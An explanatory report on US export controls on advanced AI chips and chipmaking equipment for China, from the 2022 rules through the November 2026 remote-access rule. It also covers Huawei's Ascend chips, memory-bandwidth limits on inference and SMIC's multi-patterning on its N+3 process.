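# Export controls on advanced chipmaking and how Chinese chip designers respond

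## What an AI chip is made of and where supply can be cut

Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The United States has tightened its controls on chip sales to China since 2018, and since October 2022 it has aimed them at the processors that train and run AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls now cover those processors, the fast memory that supplies their data and many of the machines that make both, and the United States has negotiated similar limits on machines with Japan and the Netherlands. The newest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. It extends them to data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese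 companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese designers respond by joining and stacking the chips they can still get, linking hundreds or thousands of them into one machine, and developing their own memory and software.

Six companies matter most. Nvidia, in California, designs the AI processors that most of the world uses. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. It is the most advanced foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Huawei, in Shenzhen, built its business on telephone network equipment and is now China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. HiSilicon is Huawei's chip-design subsidiary. SMIC, in Shanghai, is China's leading foundry, and CXMT, in Hefei, is the country's largest memory manufacturer.

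### From the design file to the data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised in the multiplications and additions that make up a neural network. It holds tens of billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. Engineers instead describe what the circuit should do, and design software turns the description into a layout and checks it. Three suppliers dominate this software: Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and Siemens EDA, which Siemens runs largely from there. In May 2025 BIS told the suppliers that they needed a licence to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. China has a domestic supplier, Empyrean, and Li describes its growing role among Chinese memory makers in *China's memory makers adopt domestic EDA*. But a memory chip repeats one small cell billions of times,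 so it is probably a less demanding test of such software than an AI processor.

The finished design goes to a foundry, which prints it onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows, and the foundry repeats the cycle dozens of times to build up the layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them, though it can buy some DUV machines. SMIC therefore prints each of its finest layers in several coarser steps, which takes more time and money.

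Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace foreign chipmaking equipment, and lithography machines are harder to replace than etching and deposition tools. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made DUV lithography machine in September 2025. Chinese efforts have reportedly also produced partial EUV prototypes, but CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a summary of a paper from The Substrate, says these are most likely far from reliable tools. In etching and deposition, where Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead, China has its own established firms, such as Naura and AMEC.

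Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and name it in nanometres. A newer node packs more transistors into the same area, so a designer can fit more arithmetic units on a chip. Smaller transistors also need less charge to switch, so each operation takes less energy, and a data centre with a fixed power supply can do more computation.

Process names are a poor guide to transistor density. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production, a "7 nm" process called N+3, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, a "3 nm" process, fits about 224 million. That makes N3P about twice as dense, whereas it would be about 5.4 times as dense (7/3, squared) if the names were actual feature sizes. The labels are loose enough that Epoch AI also calls N+3 a 5–7 nm-class process.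 It expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead in density through 2030, while CEIAS estimates that China's processor manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC's.

After printing, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies, single pieces of silicon, and tests them. The share that works is the yield. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die, and AI chips are close to the maximum die size of around 850 square millimetres. Epoch AI illustrates the effect by assuming that a phone chip of 137 square millimetres yields 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

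That arithmetic probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in a chip that was supposed to be better. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Many of the older dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the new ones depend much more on SMIC. On the assumption above, a 400-square-millimetre die would yield about 35%, against 18% for the larger one. The analysis firm TechInsights doubted in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 would be viable for data-centre chips, because of low yields, but Huawei has gone ahead with it, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders mostly have only estimates of the process's actual yields on these dies.

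A processor also needs memory to hold the model. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked vertically beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of short connections. Three companies supply nearly all of it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times the figure a year before. But that growth came from a shortage of ordinary memory. According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of 25 November 2026, even though Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch AI's model gives a somewhat higher estimate, with CXMT and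 a smaller firm, XMC, supplying enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. On either account, memory is where China's supply is shortest.

The next step is packaging, in which the processor dies and memory stacks go onto an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that joins them closely enough to work almost as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, for example, combines two large dies with eight stacks of HBM. TSMC leads in packaging too, with a process called CoWoS, and ASE of Taiwan is the other major supplier. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists CoWoS among the technologies to which China's access remains severely constrained. But China's own large packaging companies, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, have decades of experience assembling chips for foreign customers, and US rules leave much of the equipment for joining dies uncontrolled. The Congressional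 Research Service considers this a possible gap in the controls, because a company that cannot make one advanced chip may be able to combine several older ones.

The packaged chip then goes onto a circuit board with its power supply and a host processor. The boards go into racks, and two kinds of network connect the chips. A scale-up network makes a group of chips work as one machine. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, each of 72 processors can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. A scale-out network joins these machines into a cluster and gives each Nvidia chip about 100 gigabytes per second. China can largely supply its own networking equipment, which was Huawei's original business. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips in one scale-up network and gives each roughly 400 gigabytes per second.

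The hardware also needs software that divides a model among the chips and schedules their work. Nvidia's is CUDA, which developers have built on since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Huawei writes CANN itself, so no one can embargo it. The export controls therefore did not create this weakness, and changing them would not remove it.

### What limits the speed of one chip

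Manufacturers advertise AI chips by peak arithmetic, in operations per second. Often a chip cannot get near that figure, because data does not arrive fast enough from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, reduced the problem to one line:

attainable performance = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes that the memory can deliver per second. Operations per byte is how much arithmetic the program does on each byte it fetches. On a graph, the bound slopes upward and then runs flat, like a roofline, which gives the model its name. Williams and his colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth, the second with slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic of the first. By their rule, a program that did less than one operation per byte could gain nothing from the second's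 faster arithmetic.

Language models fall on both sides of the line. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run in two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The weights of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The model can run on an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 terabytes per second. Those speeds come from *All About Rooflines*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook by Google DeepMind engineers. Their ratio is about 295 operations per byte, the point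 at which the chip's arithmetic and memory are in balance. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

| | Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | Decode, one token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 32 trillion | 16 billion |
| Weights read | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Operations per byte | 2,000 | 1 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 32 ms | 0.016 ms |
| Time for the reading | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms |
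| What sets the pace | arithmetic | memory |

During decode the chip does about 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of one per cent of its advertised speed, so doubling its arithmetic speed would not speed up decode.

Operators reduce this problem by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights then yields a token for each of them. With around 300 users in a batch, an H100 would spend about as long computing as reading the weights. But every conversation also has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which the chip must read again for each new one. That part of decode stays limited by memory whatever the size of the batch. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for this model takes half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens of context and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000, which is more than the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory,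 so it would have room for the weights and three conversations of the longer length.

The distinction matters for Huawei because it lets a designer choose which part of a chip to make weaker. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies. By Huawei's specifications, both do 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit number format, but the 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory and the 950DT reads 4. If the same Llama model is stored in 8 bits, its weights take 8 gigabytes, and the rule gives 32 milliseconds for the prefill on either version. Each token of decode takes at least 5 milliseconds on the 950PR and 2 on the 950DT. An H100 in the same format would need about 16 milliseconds for the prefill and 2.4 per token. These times are lower bounds calculated from data sheets. Real software falls short of the specified performance, probably by more on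 Ascend than on Nvidia. Epoch AI infers that Huawei put plentiful, slower memory into the 950PR, which is meant for prefill, and saved its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

### Using more of a weaker chip

Few commercially important models fit on one chip. GPT-3, from 2020, needs 350 gigabytes to store its weights at 16 bits. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, so it would take fourteen 950DT chips, with 144 gigabytes each, just to store its weights. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips.

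Chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly. How To Scale Your Model describes the simplest case, in which two chips split one matrix multiplication. Each does half of the arithmetic and gets a partial sum for every entry of the result, which it must send to the other. The roofline rule applies again, with the link in place of the memory. For chips that do 197 trillion operations per second over a link of 45 gigabytes per second, the link limits their speed unless the dimension along which they split the matrices exceeds about 8,750, which is roughly the size found in large models. A chip half as fast would halve that threshold, so weaker chips are easier to keep busy over a given link. But when the job is split among more chips, each has less arithmetic to do, while the partial result it must send stays the same size. At some point the transfers take longer than the computation,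 and adding more chips helps little.

Mixture-of-experts models are somewhat better suited to machines built from many modest chips, because they need a lot of memory and comparatively little arithmetic. Each model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token, but all the experts must stay in memory. However, tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold their experts.

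A designer without access to the best factories can, in principle, compensate by supplying more chips. How many more depends on whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth is the limit. In the 4-bit format FP4, Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion operations per second against 2 quadrillion for Huawei's Ascend 950, and it reads 8 terabytes per second from memory against the 950DT's 4. On paper, then, Huawei needs almost seven chips to match one B300 in prefill and two in decode. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. At those prices, Huawei's customers would pay over three times as much for the same arithmetic and about the same for memory bandwidth. The Ascend price is a guess, since no authoritative one exists.

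Electricity costs are harder to reduce. An older node uses more energy per operation, and moving data takes more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on them. Larger groups of chips also need more switches and optical modules, which use power and add parts that can fail.

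Huawei has to make several Ascend chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, but Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million.

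## The US rules from 2022 to November 2026

BIS restricted processors and chipmaking machines in October 2022, high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, the services of foreign foundries in January 2025, and processors rented abroad in November 2026.

The stated reasons for the controls are largely military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says the first rule, of 7 October 2022, was meant to restrict exports that would "advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts". BIS argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve "weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems, and high-tech surveillance applications", and says China has a "goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". BIS also wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade",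 but the controls cover every buyer in China, including companies that want the chips only for civilian uses such as running a chatbot.

### How US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

Many of the restricted goods, such as TSMC's processors and SK hynix's memory, never pass through the United States. BIS controls them mainly through the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule.

The Entity List names foreign companies that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed company goods subject to US export rules needs a licence, often even for ordinary goods, and for many of these companies BIS refuses licences by default. BIS listed Huawei and HiSilicon in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. But a listing by itself only affects goods that come from the United States or contain enough American parts or technology, so after May 2019 TSMC could still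 make the chips HiSilicon designed.

BIS stopped this in 2020 with a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. Such a rule applies US law to a product made abroad if the product, or the essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Practically every advanced foundry uses American etching, deposition or inspection machines, so practically every advanced chip meets this test. The rule therefore needs a second condition to avoid covering the whole industry, and in this case the condition is that the buyer is Huawei. If TSMC makes a die for Huawei on a line with American machines, it needs a licence from Washington, even though no American company is involved in the sale. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020.

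Later versions use other conditions. The October 2022 version depends on the chip's performance and destination. In December 2024 BIS added one version for chipmaking machines and another for companies on the Entity List marked "Footnote 5". *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that BIS added 140 more organisations to the list the same day.

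### Which processors need a licence

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It sold them to China legally for about a year.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and judged chips by arithmetic alone. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

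TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step is a multiplication and an addition, which data sheets count as two operations, so TPP is the data-sheet speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. BIS uses the peak speed the manufacturer claims and doesn't measure it independently.

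A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around, because a buyer could order many small chips below the limit and join them. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The area includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that most foundries have used since about the 16 nm generation. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the thresholds are these:

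| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | licence, unless BIS clears the sale after advance notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | licence, unless BIS clears the sale after advance notice |

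Under these limits, a single-die chip must have a TPP below 2,400. At 2,400, it would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to get its density below 1.6, and the largest possible die is around 850. A chip just under 2,400 needs a die larger than about 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2.

Nvidia's H20 fits this space. It uses the same large die as the H100 with most of the arithmetic disabled, and disabled silicon still counts as area. Nvidia's specifications for the two chips give the following:

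| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the limit. Nvidia gave the chip 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100 but more and faster memory, since the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. The rule thus made the H20 poor for training but left it good for writing answers. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the previous section, an H20 would need at least 216 milliseconds to read the 2,000-token prompt, compared with 32 for an H100, but only 4 milliseconds to write each token of the answer, compared with 4.8.

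By the same formula, Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000, more than three times the H20's. Its 950DT version matches the H20's memory bandwidth.

The October 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China to several dozen other countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS presumes that it will approve licences for most other buyers in the added countries. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the package was meant to close loopholes and limit Beijing's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

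### Chipmaking machines and the allied rules

The October 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, to keep China from making the chips it could no longer buy. It required a licence for equipment going to any Chinese plant that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nm or below, DRAM (working memory) at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. It also barred American citizens and residents from supporting such plants without a licence. Engineers from American toolmakers left Chinese factories within days.

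The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls, because ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon are Japanese. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and requires licences for 23 kinds of equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. It exempts 42 friendly countries and territories from the strictest procedure. China is not among them, although the rule does not name it.

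The Netherlands had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. From 1 September 2023 it also required licences for more advanced immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i up. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines with the same light. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, when bound for advanced Chinese plants, by setting the permitted share of American content in them at zero. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024.

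In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 24 more types of equipment and three types of software to its export controls. BIS said its new foreign direct product rules were meant "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. The rule for equipment exempts Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that BIS judged to have comparable controls.

All these rules share a practical weakness. Much of the equipment that makes 28 nm chips, which China may produce freely, can also make 7 nm chips if the factory repeats enough steps. BIS therefore has to rely on the buyer's stated use for the machine and on its own knowledge of which plants do advanced work.

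### Memory and foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, was also the first to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a product in its own right. It requires a licence for any stack with a memory bandwidth density above 2, calculated as bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by area in square millimetres. An HBM3 stack, the kind on an H100, delivers up to 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 7. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production was over the limit. An exception covers some sales below 3.3, but little except older generations qualifies. The foreign direct product rule also applies to HBM, so Samsung and SK hynix need American licences to sell it to China.

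When memory is already packaged with a processor and the package's main function is computing, BIS applies only the TPP and density thresholds, not the limit on memory. A bare HBM3 stack therefore needed a licence from December 2024, while an H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same memory attached did not. The exception makes sense for a rule about processors, but it let China keep importing HBM in large quantities and gave some buyers an incentive to take the packages apart.

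Foreign foundries were harder to control because they often don't know whose chip they are making. Under the October 2023 rule, they had to treat it as a warning sign if a company with a Chinese parent ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But in 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei Ascend processor. Press reports traced the die to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business with Huawei.

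BIS then reversed the burden of proof. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued in January 2025, a foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes at 14 or 16 nm or below is a restricted data-centre processor. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is a company that BIS has approved, or one that qualifies as authorised.
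- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved attests to the same limit. For chips without HBM the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The count covers the whole package, so a designer can't stay below the limit by splitting a large processor into small dies. At roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, typical of TSMC's 7 nm generation, just one of the two dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would hold 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. On newer processes, the limit affects much smaller chips. At Epoch AI's density figure for TSMC's N3P, 30 billion transistors fit into 134 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor, so a Chinese designer of phone chips may have to prove that it isn't making AI accelerators.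 According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule makes this harder by narrowing the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

### The H20 and the H200

While the published rules grew stricter, the government changed its mind several times about sales of Nvidia's chips to China. The H20 needed no licence when Nvidia began selling it in 2024. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed one. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government was now restricting processors for their memory bandwidth, although no published threshold included that measure. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

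In July 2025, during trade talks with Beijing, the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August President Trump confirmed that, in return, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The arrangement was legally awkward because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors that autumn that the government had not published a regulation implementing it. Few H20s went to China, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

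On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25% share. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, and it has faster memory. A proclamation in January 2026 turned the share into a 25% tariff on imports of such chips into the United States. The tariff applies to Nvidia's chips bound for China because they come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing first.

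The testing is one condition of the rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B300 is far above them. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

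- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the sales will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers need;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised users from renting the chips;
- an independent American laboratory has confirmed the specifications.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remained for other exports, such as those to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS said the change was necessary to "ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", but in 2023 it had cited national security to justify refusing much weaker chips. The two positions are compatible only if selling China some good chips strengthens American leadership more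 than it strengthens China, and BIS gives no evidence for that in the rule.

Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it had received some licences. They also cite a Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's best processors outside China. BIS had issued an opinion in 2009, confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia processors and rent them to a company in Beijing. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate from Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data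 centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, had projected that this rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

It was also unclear whether Chinese companies could buy the chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. The 2023 rule seemed to forbid this, but in January 2025 BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme. According to Morrison Foerster, this left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that sales to foreign units of Chinese companies need a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials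 disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

BIS released the remote-access rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule controls advanced processors according to their use, and still doesn't define renting out a computer as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers these processors needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means a total TPP above 12,000,000, which is about 760 H100s, or 220 B300s, enough to fill three of Nvidia's 72-processor racks.

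Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid. Data centres that share work and data over a network count as one. An operator that bought chips to serve other customers needs a licence if it later uses them to serve Chinese customers. American chips in a foreign-made server remain subject to the rules, however small their share of the server's value. A Chinese company could, in principle, still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres. That might be enough for running models, but not for training a large one, which needs closely linked chips.

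Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Goods already in transit have a conditional 30-day grace period. The rules also exempt "commercial recommender" uses, presumably the software that chooses videos and products for users. That exception would matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

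The rule also restores the licence requirements for the groups of countries that the 2023 rule covered, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert chips to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sales. The rule formally rescinds most of the January 2025 licensing scheme, including its control on the weights of advanced AI models, but keeps the advanced-computing version of the foreign direct product rule in force worldwide. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

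The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also commits to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable", and those assertions could expose operators to penalties for business they had thought lawful.

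The effects began within days. Tencent told investors on 18 November that reduced access to computing power could lengthen the development of a future Hunyuan model. According to Kok and colleagues, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the rule.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told CNN on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that sales of next-generation chips would face stricter procedures. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports his remarks, citing Bloomberg. On the same day, Michael McCaul, a Republican member of the House,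 said he expected bipartisan support for legislation on chip exports in the next Congress. The House had already passed a bill on remote access in January 2026. A statute would be harder to reverse than the letters and licensing policies that governed the H20 and H200.

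## SMIC's N+3 process and chipmaking without EUV

The equipment rules leave SMIC with DUV lithography machines, which use 193 nm light. The finest wires in its N+3 process repeat every 32.5 nm, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. No DUV machine can print lines that close together in one exposure, so SMIC forms them in several steps, which lowers its yield.

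### Printing lines finer than the light allows

The distance from one line to the next is the pitch. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print follows from one formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The water in an immersion machine raises it to as much as 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating. Engineers have brought k1 down to about 0.28 in production, and it can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. At 0.28, the formula gives a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. An EUV machine with 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33 can print N+3's 32.5 nm pitch in one exposure with k1 at 0.40, well above the 0.25 limit.

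SMIC gets below 80 nm with self-aligned double patterning (SADP), the simplest form of multi-patterning it uses on these layers. To make lines at a pitch of 40 nm:

1. The lithography machine prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and the factory etches them into a sacrificial layer, leaving each line about 20 nm wide.
2. A deposition machine covers the lines with an even film 20 nm thick.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down. It removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the side walls of the lines.
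4. The factory dissolves the original lines. Two side walls remain for each of them, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. Another etch transfers this finer pattern to the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats steps 2 to 4, using the side walls as the new starting lines. A pitch of 130 nm becomes 65 nm and then 32.5 nm. Both methods produce long unbroken lines, so the factory needs extra exposures to cut them into separate wires.

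The formula shows which layers need which treatment. These are the values of k1 that a DUV machine would need for four of N+3's wiring layers, numbered upward from the transistors:

| Layer | Pitch | One exposure | SADP | SAQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 32.5 nm | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| M1 | 38 nm | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| M2 | 40 nm | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| M4 | 80 nm | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

Values below 0.25 are impossible, so M0 needs quadruple patterning, while M1 and M2 can barely be made with double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner took cross-sections that are consistent with this. They also infer that SMIC uses self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors.

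These extra steps slow production. A wafer typically needs a day or more in the factory for every mask, and the cuts need their own masks. The extra exposures also take up time on lithography machines that SMIC can't easily replace. One of ASML's older immersion machines exposes up to 275 wafers an hour, or about 200,000 a month if it runs without a break. If an N+3 wafer needed 40 such exposures (an assumed number), one machine could support at most 5,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes around eight months from blank wafer to finished package.

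Alignment is also harder because every cut has to land on the correct wire, although the side walls form in the right place by themselves. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, the machine that ASML is still allowed to sell to China aligns to within 1.6 nm, and ASML's latest DUV model to less than 1 nm. Two exposures with independent errors of 1.6 nm can end up about 2.3 nm apart (1.6 × √2), which is a seventh of the half-pitch on M0. SMIC may own some better machines from before the Dutch restrictions.

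Extra steps also add defects, because every coating, etch and exposure can leave a particle or an uneven edge. If each of 20 extra steps ruined half a per cent of the dies, the factory would lose about a tenth of them. Slight errors in film thickness also make the spacing uneven. Ahmad and Wagner found that line widths on M0 alternated between about 21.5 and 24 nm, and that its trenches narrowed towards the bottom more than those on M1 and M2.

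### Three generations of 7 nm

SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+1 was on the market by 2022 in a bitcoin-mining chip. N+2 followed in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S. With this phone processor, Huawei resumed using its own flagship chips after losing access to TSMC. N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

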